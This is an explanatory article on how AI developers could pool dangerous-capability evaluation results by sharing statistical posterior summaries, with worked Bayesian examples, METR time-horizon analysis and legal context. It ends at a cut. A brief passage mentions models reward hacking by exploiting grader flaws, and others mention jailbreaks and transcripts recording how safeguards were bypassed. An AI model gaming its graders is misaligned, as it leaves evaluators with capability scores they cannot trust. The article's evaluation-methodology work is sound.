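# Pooling dangerous-capability evaluations through posterior summaries: what is lost when correlations are dropped

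## Why would AI developers pool evaluation results but keep the transcripts private?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as a serious cyberattack or the development of a biological weapon. AI developers run these evaluations on their own models, usually before release. If several developers pool their results, each can draw on more evidence than it could gather alone. In one narrow form of pooling, a developer fits a statistical model to its own results, keeps the raw records, and sends another developer only a few numbers that summarize the outcome. The receiver uses those numbers as the starting point for its own analysis.

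There is no known published case of AI developers pooling evaluation results while keeping the transcripts private. Researchers in other fields, such as epidemiology, pool results this way, and the quantitative evidence on how well it works comes from those fields and from probability theory. The case for applying it to AI evaluations rests on argument.

### From a test run to a safeguard

In many of these evaluations, the model works as an agent. The developer gives it a task, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer, and the model issues commands, reads the output and chooses its next step, sometimes for hours. The transcript is the full record of one run, including the instructions, every command and reply, any reasoning the model wrote down, and the final result. A person or an automated grader (often another language model) then marks the run as a success or a failure.

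Developers use evaluation results to decide what safeguards a model needs. A developer's safety framework, the document that sets out how it will handle severe risks, names capability thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. A threshold might be that the model enables a user with little training to carry out a serious cyberattack. Evaluators have to turn this description into something measurable, such as a success rate on a set of tasks or a point on a success curve, which gives the model's chance of completing a task as a function of the task's difficulty. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the developer is expected to tighten security around the model's files, block certain requests or hold back the release. An estimate that is too low can put a dangerous model into use with weak safeguards, while one that is too high can delay a harmless model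 and burden its legitimate users.

### Why one developer's evidence is thin

Agent runs are expensive because a single attempt can occupy a large model and a set of virtual machines for hours. Tasks are few because specialists have to write each one and make sure that a solution exists. Small samples make estimates imprecise. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post for evaluators from Canada's innovation department, ISED, gives an example in which a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that scores 87 may therefore be no better. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, reproduces that range, and for 17 successes in 20 attempts it gives roughly 64% to 95%.

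The problem is worse on the hardest tasks, where successes are rare. If a model fails in all of 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. It takes about 100 straight failures to lower that upper bound to 3%.

Five developers with 20 failures each would have those 100 attempts between them, but the attempts would be spread across five different models. Treating them as attempts by one model would be too optimistic, because one model's failures provide little direct evidence about another's success rate. The developers might, however, use the same tasks and the same grader. Every developer's runs would then provide information about the difficulty of the tasks and the error rate of the grader.

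### Why the transcripts stay private

Sharing transcripts would be the most complete way to pool evaluations. ISED's default is to "maximize transparency", but its post says evaluators should hold back datasets with safety-critical contents, insights from adversarial testing that would help malicious actors, and test sets that could leak into training data. The post does not discuss transcripts, but the transcript of a successful run can contain all three kinds of material: the test question, the method that got past the model's safeguards, and a worked answer.

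The hazard is clearest for weapons evaluations, some of which need detailed question-and-answer pairs on how to make the weapons. ISED would allow this data to be shared only in limited contexts, after vetting, with recipients who need it for a legitimate purpose. Everyone else should get a description of how the evaluators built and validated the dataset, along with metadata and possibly some synthetic examples.

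Sharing transcripts can also leak test items, which is especially serious when the recipient is a rival developer. Once test questions enter a model's training data, a high score no longer predicts how the model will do on new tasks. ISED adds that developers can use released test sets to generate further training data, so withholding a small part of a test gives little protection. Unlike a government institute, a rival has a competing model that could be trained on the transcript. Even with good intentions on both sides, the rival would have to keep the file out of every later training run.

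ISED distinguishes three groups: the general public, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and the developer or owner of the tested system, who may need the detailed findings to fix it. A competing developer doesn't fit well into any of them. It has a professional interest in the result and could put it to good use, but it isn't responsible for the tested model and has strong commercial reasons to study it.

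Commercial interest is the third obstacle to sharing transcripts. A transcript can show how an unreleased model reasons, which instructions and tools its developer gives it, and where it fails. With enough transcripts, a competitor could also train its own model to imitate the outputs, which is called distillation. American lawmakers treat distillation by foreign rivals as a form of theft. The Office of U.S. Senator Jim Banks, in *Sen. Banks introduce bill to help American AI companies combat Chinese espionage*, described attacks that replicate advanced models "at a fraction of the cost".

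Competition law is another reason for caution. In the United States, as in most large economies, an exchange of commercially sensitive information between rivals can be unlawful in itself, and an evaluation of an unreleased model may well reveal how strong the next product is and when it will be ready. It is debatable how much this hinders sharing safety results. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by Senators Banks and Adam Schiff, would exempt companies that exchange information on certain AI security risks in good faith. The listed risks include substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons, and the permitted purposes include "evaluating" and "testing", so the exemption would seem to cover a summary of cyberattack evaluations. But a company that invokes it would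 have to prove that security was its only purpose, and a receiver would need internal controls against other uses. The exemption also excludes price and cost data, and a transcript that logs how much computation each run used is closer to cost data than a mean and a standard deviation are.

Most antitrust specialists who have commented see no need for an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a round-up of expert opinion published in November, the most common view was that existing law suffices but that agency guidance would help, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a planned collaboration in advance. One respondent who opposed an exemption still acknowledged that going without one "risks chilling procompetitive conduct due to fear of legal risk". The Chamber had asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities,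 which is a much harder case than exchanging test results. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was also addressing that harder case when he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that he was giving a personal opinion, days after the head of Anthropic had asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace of development. The law seems more likely to add delay and legal fees to the sharing of evaluation results than to prohibit it.

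### What a summary contains

A summary avoids most of these difficulties because it contains no test items, methods of attack or model outputs. An example shows what it does contain. Suppose a developer's automated grader sometimes passes a failed run by mistake. The developer doesn't know the share of runs in which the model truly succeeds or the share that the grader wrongly passes. Before testing, the developer believes each is around 5%, give or take 3 percentage points. This starting belief, expressed as a probability distribution, is the prior. The 3 percentage points are the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the distribution is bell-shaped, the truth lies within one standard deviation of the mean about two-thirds of the time.

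The developer now makes 1,000 short runs, and the grader passes 100 of them. If the grader never fails a real success, that 10% is the sum of true successes and wrongful passes. The runs fix the sum to within about one percentage point but leave open how it divides between the two. In the posterior, the distribution that takes the data into account, each share still has a mean of 5%, and its standard deviation has shrunk only from 3 percentage points to about 2.2.

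Besides those four numbers, the posterior contains the correlation between the two estimates, which measures how closely their errors are related on a scale from -1 to 1. The two rates must add up to about 10%, so if the true success rate is higher than 5%, the rate of wrongful passes must be lower by nearly the same amount. The correlation is therefore about -0.9, and it contains most of what the developer learned from its 1,000 runs.

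Suppose a second developer uses the same grader on similar runs, checks the marks by hand and finds that wrongful passes make up 3% of all runs. Anyone with the first developer's full posterior can then conclude that the first developer's model truly succeeds in nearly 7% of runs, with a standard deviation of just under one point. Someone with only the means and standard deviations has no grounds to change the original estimate of 5%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The two estimates would fall on opposite sides of a 6% capability threshold.

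An evaluator could easily send a summary that omits the correlation of -0.9 and still follow ISED's guidance in full. ISED proposes that almost all evaluations should report confidence intervals, but these describe one score at a time, and its post does not mention correlations between estimates.

### What developers exchange now

The main channel between American developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 all of its member firms signed an agreement on sharing safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the firms' experts and lawyers had spent the preceding year defining its scope and the legal protections it needed. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

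- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, including details of the likely attackers;
- capabilities of concern, such as those relevant to weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or a model's ability to act autonomously.

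Evaluation results would fall under the last category, but it is hard to tell whether the firms have shared any. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information of the kinds covered, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets related to dangerous prompts in biology and cybersecurity. Pooling would require a common test, and these datasets are a step towards one, but they do not show how any given model performed. The update does not mention statistical summaries of results. The Forum planned to try sharing information with frontier AI companies outside its membership. Its web page *FMF Information Sharing*, which lists documents up to May 2026, gives the same three categories as before.

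A planned standards body may become a second channel. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one, following a proposal that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had made in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that it would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's summary of the reports, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), said that it would set rules for how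 developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors are certified. There is no known report of a launch as of early December 2026.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the plan, reported that the working group was still discussing whether the body should take part in safety and capability tests itself. If it did, it could collect every member's results in one place. If it only wrote standards, it could still make pooling easier by getting developers to run the same tests. The pool would be small at first, since Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to be in the initial round of assessments. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere has already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and a shared body of evidence that only its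 contributors could consult would lend some support to that complaint.

The voluntary accord that several technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 does less to support pooling. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. These measures all operate within a single company or between a company and its auditor.

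None of the public descriptions of these arrangements mentions developers sending one another statistical summaries of evaluation results. The Forum's agreement seems broad enough to permit it, and the Forum's confidential channel could presumably carry a short table of numbers as easily as a collection of jailbreaks. Whether developers should share summaries depends on whether a receiver would reach the same conclusion from them as from the full results, and on how much is lost when a summary gives each estimate separately, without the correlations between them.

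## What could two developers estimate jointly?

Developers that test different models can't simply average their results, but they may be able to estimate other quantities jointly. Besides task difficulty and the grader's error rate, these could include how long a human expert needs for each task, how much better prompting and tools raise a score, and how a score relates to real-world harm. A better estimate of any of these improves each developer's estimate of its own model.

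None of them is automatically common to both developers. A grader's error rate depends partly on the outputs it grades. Some models exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, which is known as reward hacking, and the same grader will wrongly pass these models more often than models that don't. The error rate also depends on how carefully people check the grades. The nonprofit evaluator METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to re-score them, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A developer that skipped this review would have a different error rate even with the same grading software.

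The gain from better prompting and tools also varies between models. In *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) measured how more reasoning effort affected two older OpenAI models on GAIA, a benchmark for agents. More effort helped o3-mini on easy, medium and hard tasks, but did not help o1 on the hard ones. If the gain differs between two models from one company, it probably differs between companies too.

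The relationship between scores and harm matters most for capability thresholds and is the hardest to estimate. The most direct evidence comes from human-uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help. The UK AI Security Institute's web post on the same methods, *HiBayES*, suggests that these methods could one day predict uplift results from automated tests. Developers that pooled their paired test scores and uplift results would have more data for such predictions than any of them has alone, provided that a given score means about the same thing for different models.

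### The success curve

In its simplest form, a success curve is a straight line on the scale of log-odds:

log-odds of success = a − b·x

Here x is the base-2 logarithm of the human task time in minutes, so x rises by one whenever the time doubles. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 0 at a 50% chance of success, about 1.4 at 80% and about −1.4 at 20%. The model's log-odds on a one-minute task are a, and the slope b is how much the log-odds fall with each doubling. The 50% point is therefore at x = a/b.

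For a model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, the curve predicts a 50% chance of success at x = 7, or 128 minutes. The predicted chance is 86% on a 16-minute task, 80% on a task of about 26 minutes, and 24% on an eight-hour task.

METR's "time horizon" is this 50% point, expressed in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks that they gave to both AI agents and human professionals. They found that the models' 80% points were four to six times shorter than their 50% points, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.6.

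The slope is a good candidate for joint estimation. METR's standard method fits a and b separately for every model, but a single slope for all models appears to work better. METR (2026) left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and compared the predictions with the results on the missing family. A common slope predicted best of all the alternatives METR tried. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, repeated the comparison with 26 models and 228 tasks, and the common slope scored better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Both results come from one organisation's tasks, though, and developers with different agents or task styles might not share a slope.

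A poorly known slope can badly distort the 50% point. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest 50% point of any model it had measured by March 2026. When METR replaced the model's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% point fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better. The added successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Most tasks are much longer than one minute, so a change in the slope b changes the value of a that fits them. The estimates of a and b are therefore correlated, and a summary that gives them separately omits this correlation.

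Two developers could also jointly estimate human task times. These are expensive to collect, and no AI model takes part in producing them, so sharing them reveals nothing about an unreleased product. They are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. By its figures, the average of four successful attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.6 80% of the time. If a second developer added four more, the factor would fall to about 1.4. Of the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, 29% had no usable timings, so an expert's estimate was used instead.

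Developers would gain more from agreeing on whom to time than from timing more people, because extra timings do not help if everyone measures the wrong kind of person. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers on a small set of real coding jobs. Two developers could therefore give one model very different 50% points just by timing different groups. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that random uncertainty in METR's human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the 50% points by a factor of 2.3.

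The need for good timings grows as tasks get longer. METR's 228-task suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update, which uses a revised method. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Few people will make several timed attempts at a task that takes weeks, and open-ended work is harder to grade.

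### How shared tasks put two models on one scale

The time a task takes humans is only a stand-in for its difficulty. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, instead estimates difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of success equal an AI model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and the analysis estimates all abilities and difficulties at once.

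This works across developers only if something connects their results. Suppose one developer's model passes 73% of its runs and another's passes 27%, each on its own developer's tasks, giving log-odds of +1 and −1. The first model may have an ability of 1 and have faced tasks of difficulty 0, while the second has an ability of 3 and faced tasks of difficulty 4. Or all the tasks could have difficulty 0, and the second model could have an ability of −1. Both accounts fit the results perfectly, and more runs would not distinguish them, because each developer's scale has its own arbitrary zero.

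If both models attempt the same tasks and pass 73% and 27% of the time, the first is ahead by 2 logits, however difficult the tasks are. Each developer can also keep some tasks private and place them on the common scale once the shared tasks have linked the two scales. If there are only a few shared tasks, the link is weak, because one task that happens to suit a particular model can shift the whole comparison.

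Two developers could line up their scales using a shared model instead of shared tasks. Each would run the same publicly available model on its own private tasks, so neither would have to show the other any test questions. The model would have to succeed at some of the hard tasks, because if it failed all of them, its results would set only a lower limit on their difficulty.

Researchers already build common scales from public results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks so that models tested on different ones can be compared. Epoch sets the zero and unit of the resulting index by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to existing results from many agent benchmarks and obtained a ranking similar to Epoch's. *BRIDGE* (2026) also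 estimates difficulty from models' results, then uses METR's timed tasks to convert it into the time a human would need.

Task difficulty does not rise evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the models' results and found that it hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose 50% point rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both have improved tenfold on METR's scale. The relationship also changes with the type of work. METR (2026) reported that 50% points were 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software tasks. A curve fitted to software tasks should not be used as evidence in a biology evaluation without a new check.

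Developers who use the same tasks also share errors. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones makes every model look more capable. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in their 50% points were highly correlated between models for this reason. Much of this error cancels when models are compared with each other, which makes those comparisons more precise. But capability thresholds are usually absolute levels, and the error does not cancel when a model is measured against an absolute level. Five developers using the same unrepresentative tasks would all be wrong in the same direction, and anyone who treated their results as independent would be overconfident.

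A small share of the tasks can change an estimate substantially. About 15% of METR's suite is public, and when METR removed those tasks, the 50% point of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is good at a type of task that is common among them.

### Complete, partial and no pooling

Developers with comparable results still have to decide how much one developer's evidence should change another's estimate. Suppose several developers have precisely measured how much a new set of tools raises their models' log-odds of success, and the average gain is 0.4. Another developer tries the tools on its own model and measures a gain of 1.0, with a standard error of 0.5.

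With no pooling, the developer keeps its estimate of 1.0 and ignores the others. With complete pooling, it assumes that the true gain is the same for everyone, and its noisy measurement barely moves the common estimate of 0.4. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two numbers, which pulls the developer's estimate towards the average, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. The weight on the developer's own result is τ²/(τ² + s²), where s is the standard error of that result and τ is the standard deviation of the true gains across developers. This weight is about a quarter if τ is 0.3, which gives an estimate of 0.56, and 80% if τ is 1, which gives 0.88.

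A hierarchical model estimates τ from the data. It treats each developer's true value as a draw from a shared distribution, usually bell-shaped, whose mean and standard deviation are also unknown. If the developers' results differ by more than measurement error can explain, the estimate of τ goes up and the model pools less.

Three to six developers provide very little data for estimating τ. A developer can run its tests thousands of times, but it contributes only one draw from the distribution. The table is based on an assumed observed standard deviation of 0.3 for the other developers' gains, and uses the standard 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation. It shows where partial pooling would move the single noisy measurement of 1.0 if τ were at either end of that interval, taking the average of 0.4 as exact.

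| Other developers | Range for τ | Pooled estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 to 1.9 | 0.45 to 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.19 to 0.74 | 0.47 to 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.24 to 0.40 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

With three other developers, the data can't rule out almost complete pooling or almost none. Errors in real measurements widen this range of plausible pooling further. The answer therefore depends heavily on the prior for τ, and a prior that favours small values will make the developers look alike. It is sensible to repeat the analysis with a small and a large τ to check whether the result stays on the same side of the capability threshold.

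Developers should be especially careful about pooling capabilities. A hierarchical model would pull the estimate for an unusually capable model down towards those of its weaker rivals, and that is the model it is most important for a dangerous-capability evaluation to catch. It is safer to pool the slope, the human times or the grader's error rate, and to have each developer estimate its own model's capability, *a*, separately.

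### HiBayES and the case for hierarchical models

HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues' framework, applies hierarchical models to AI evaluations. One example compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. In the statistical model, each AI model varies around an overall level of performance. Each AI model's results in coding and reasoning vary around its own level, and the individual benchmarks vary around those results. The analysis estimates a separate standard deviation for each layer. None of the examples has a layer for developers, but the paper mentions differences between developers as another source of variation that one could include.

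The priors for these standard deviations can be strict. In the simplest example, the prior gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between coding and reasoning is below 0.2 in log-odds, or about five percentage points for a model that scores near 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds. With more than 8,000 questions, the data easily overrode the prior. If there were only 20 questions in each area and the standard deviation stayed near 0.1, partial pooling would give each area's own result at most 5% of the weight. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but part of its stability with so little data comes from the prior.

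HiBayES also deals with the common tendency of models in agent evaluations to pass a given task every time or never. It got a better fit on GAIA when each task had its own success rate. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in METR's data, where all of a model's runs on a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% expected if runs were independent. Ten attempts at one task therefore give much less information than single attempts at ten tasks, and a developer that counts every run as independent will understate the uncertainty in the summary it shares.

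Luettgau and colleagues' argument about thresholds applies to any developer with a safety framework. They imagine a threshold of 25% correct answers on some benchmark. A model that scores 75% is clearly over it, but hardly anyone would consider 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous. They conclude that developers need decision rules based on probability. Suppose a model answers 24 of 100 questions correctly and the developer starts with a flat prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely. The probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is then about 44%. With 26 correct answers, it is about 62%. A developer that required 90% confidence that its model was below the threshold would add safeguards in both cases, whereas one that looked only at the score would add them only in the second. Someone still has to choose the 90%, because statistics can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

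The main alternative to a hierarchical model is the cluster bootstrap. A bootstrap draws many artificial datasets from the real one, with repeats allowed, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the results. The cluster version draws whole groups at a time. In the example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), drawing a person means taking all the texts that person wrote. For an agent evaluation, the group could be a task with all its runs.

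*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a comparison from 2026, tested both methods along with two simpler ones that ignore the grouping. The simpler methods gave biased estimates, which could make two models look different when they were not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the gain from reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. This is good evidence that the hierarchical model's estimates are stable, but a strong prior can also keep an estimate steady at the wrong value. The groups in the comparison were also not developers. With only three developers, the cluster bootstrap would work poorly, since one in nine artificial datasets would contain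 the same developer three times.

Luettgau and colleagues come close to proposing the pooling that developers would need. They suggest that evaluators could store their posteriors and use them as priors for new evaluations, either keeping them private within a company or sharing them openly with other researchers.

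## How does one developer's posterior become another's prior?

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible value of the unknown quantity by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the actual data if that value were true. Rescaling the products to add up to one gives the posterior. If two datasets are independent once the unknown quantity is fixed, their joint likelihood is the product of the separate likelihoods, so the full-data analysis multiplies the prior by the first likelihood and then by the second. An analyst who stops after the first multiplication has the first posterior, and someone else who holds only the second dataset can use that posterior as a prior to finish the calculation.

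### An exact example

Suppose developers A and B both want to know how often a publicly available model passes tasks from a common pool. Each picks its own tasks at random and runs the model once per task. Both start with the prior Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates as equally likely. A beta distribution describes uncertainty about a proportion. Each success adds one to its first number, and each failure adds one to its second.

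Developer A starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior and sees 12 successes in 40 runs, so its posterior is Beta(13, 29), with a mean of 31% and a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. A sends the parameters 13 and 29 to developer B, which uses Beta(13, 29) as its prior. B sees 9 successes and 11 failures in 20 runs and adds them to the parameters to get Beta(22, 40), with a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 6 points. An analyst who had all 60 runs and started from Beta(1, 1) would count 21 successes and 39 failures and reach the same posterior. B gets this result without knowing which tasks A used or what the model did in any of A's runs.

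The order makes no difference either, as *The Loudest Event Statistic* (2007), a physics paper on combining experiments, shows for Bayesian updating in general.

This works only if the datasets are independent given the parameters, which they wouldn't be if A and B had used the same tasks. *Sequential Bayesian inference with correlated heavy-ion datasets* (2026) reports a test from nuclear physics in which the result of passing posteriors along moved further from the full-data result as the correlation between the datasets grew. If two equally precise estimates have errors with a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their average is 22% larger than a calculation that assumes independence would give. The physics paper's exact correction uses the probability of the second dataset given the first, which B generally can't calculate without A's data. The developers could instead give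 each shared task its own difficulty parameter, which would make the runs independent given all the parameters but lengthen the summary.

Both sides also have to define the parameters the same way. If a success curve has a slope of 0.6 and *a* = 4.2 with task times in minutes, the same curve has *a* = 0.66 with times in hours. A receiver that missed the change of units would start from a badly wrong prior.

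### Several parameters at once

Most posteriors don't belong to a convenient family like the beta, but with enough data many are close to bell-shaped. For one parameter, the precision is one divided by the variance. Precisions from independent data add, and the combined mean is the precision-weighted average of the separate means. In the example, A's posterior has a precision of 201, and B's 20 runs alone give a success rate of 45% with a precision of 81. The weighted average is 0.350, close to the exact combined mean of 0.355.

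With several parameters, each precision becomes a matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. If P₁ and m₁ are the precision matrix and means of the first posterior, and P₂ and m₂ are those from the second dataset alone, then:

combined precision = P₁ + P₂

combined means = (P₁ + P₂)⁻¹ (P₁m₁ + P₂m₂)

In the grader example, 1,000 runs put the sum of true successes and wrongful passes at about 10% but did not determine the split. In units of percentage points, the prior contributes a precision of 0.11 for each share. Because the runs measure only the sum, they add 1.11 to every entry of the first developer's precision matrix, which then has 1.22 on the diagonal and 1.11 off it. The second developer's hand check put wrongful passes at 3%. If the standard deviation of that figure is 0.3 points, the second developer's matrix has a precision of 11.1 for wrongful passes and zeros everywhere else.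 The formula then reproduces the earlier estimate of the true success rate, 6.8% with a standard deviation of 0.94 points. The off-diagonal entries link the two shares, so measuring one changes the estimate of the other.

Developers may also share one parameter and keep the rest private. Suppose their models have the same slope *b* on the success curve, but each has its own *a*. A estimates the slope at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and B at 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, both after allowing for their uncertainty about *a*. The precisions are 100 and 25, so the pooled slope is 0.54. B had estimated *a* at 4.9. If each reduction of 0.1 in the slope lowers the best-fitting *a* in B's data by 0.54, B's *a* falls to about 4.0, and its 50% point rises from 128 minutes to nearly three hours. B makes this adjustment using the correlation between *a* and *b* in its own posterior, so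 A has to send only the mean and standard deviation of its slope. If the developers share two or more parameters, the summary also needs the correlations between those parameters.

### Chain and hub

More than two developers can pool in two ways. The table shows the steps for three.

| Step | Chain | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | All three adopt one model, and A chooses the prior | All three adopt one model and declare their priors |
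| Analysis | A updates the prior with its data, B updates A's posterior, and C updates B's | A, B and C each update their own prior, at the same time |
| Combination | C's posterior already covers all the data | The hub multiplies the posteriors and corrects for the priors |
| Return | C sends the result back to A and B | The hub sends the result to everyone |

With exact posteriors and the same overall prior, the chain and the hub both give the same answer as analysing all the data together. The chain needs no central party, but C receives a blend of A's and B's evidence and can't tell whether the two agreed. A hub can compare the contributions before it combines them. Jonker, Pazira and Coolen (2025), in *Bayesian Federated Inference for regression models based on non-shared medical center data*, recommend calculating an interval for the difference between one centre's estimate and that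 of the other centres, though they warn that with small samples it may be too wide to be informative. A hub can also add a late contributor without contacting the others again. But it sees each developer's separate result, so the developers have to trust it. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would be an obvious candidate for the hub.

When each developer passes on an approximate posterior, its error becomes an error in the next developer's prior, as *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) explains. New data reduce that error. According to *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026), they multiply a small error in the mean of a bell-shaped prior by roughly the ratio of the posterior variance to the prior variance. That ratio is about 0.73 when B adds its 20 runs to A's 40, so if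 A's mean were 4 points too high, B's would be nearly 3 points too high.

Each link can also add a new error. Errors that are negligible one at a time may not be negligible in total, and *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) derives conditions under which the total stays small. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) applies a stricter standard, counting the error every time someone uses the posterior for a prediction instead of only at the end. This standard suits AI developers better, because each would choose its safeguards using the posterior it had at the time. Both papers mainly address long streams of data, and their guarantees provide little assurance for a chain of three to six developers with a few dozen tasks each.

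### The double-counted prior

In a hub, each posterior already contains a prior. Suppose A and B both start from Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 0.2. With the same data as before, A's posterior is Beta(14, 36) and B's is Beta(11, 19). If the hub multiplies the two posteriors, it gets Beta(24, 54), with a mean of 0.308. The full-data analysis uses the prior once and gives Beta(23, 47), with a mean of 0.329. Counting the prior twice adds one success and seven failures that nobody observed.

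The error grows with the number of contributors. If five developers had split the same 60 runs, the product of their posteriors would contain four surplus copies of the prior, and its mean would be 0.265. A prior weighted toward low capability therefore makes a model look safer as more developers join the pool.

The remedy is to divide each posterior by its own prior, which leaves only the likelihood, and then to apply a single agreed prior:

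pooled posterior ∝ agreed prior × (A's posterior ÷ A's prior) × (B's posterior ÷ B's prior)

For normal distributions, the hub adds up the developers' posterior precision matrices, subtracts each developer's prior precision matrix, and adds the precision matrix of the agreed prior. The developers' priors can differ, but each developer's summary must include its prior so that the hub can remove it. Subtracting the precision matrices is part of dividing the prior out of the posterior, and expectation propagation, an algorithm that refines such summaries over several rounds, relies on the same kind of division.

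A chain avoids the problem as long as only the first developer adds a prior. But if A gets the final posterior back and uses it as the prior when reanalyzing its original 40 runs, those runs are counted twice. A should use that posterior as a prior only for new runs.

Because of these risks, some statisticians would rather have studies report likelihoods or raw data than posteriors. A likelihood contains only what the study's own data contributed, so readers can combine it with their own prior. *Probability and Statistical Inference*, a set of physics lecture notes, recommends combining experiments through their marginal likelihoods, which are already averaged over the parameters specific to each experiment. But a likelihood still depends on the study's statistical model, and only someone with the raw data can check whether a different model fits better.

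Blomstedt, Mesquita and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses*, argue for publishing full posteriors, partly because the priors in them can be valuable. Some biological models have too many parameters for the data alone to determine, so the estimates depend heavily on the expert knowledge in the prior. Their method leaves the priors in, treats each posterior as an uncertain observation of that study's own true value, and fits a hierarchical model to these values. In one test, they generated 12 time series of ten points each, with similar but not identical parameters. An analysis that assumed identical parameters was badly biased and overconfident, while theirs moved most of the separate estimates closer to the truth. The method also sharpened vague estimates from several tuberculosis outbreaks.

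Keeping the priors makes sense when each is based on separate knowledge. But AI developers would probably base their priors on the same public benchmarks, so a hub that kept them all would count those benchmarks several times. It would be safer to divide the priors out and let a developer with private knowledge, such as results from its earlier models, submit that as data.

### Posterior passing in a simulation

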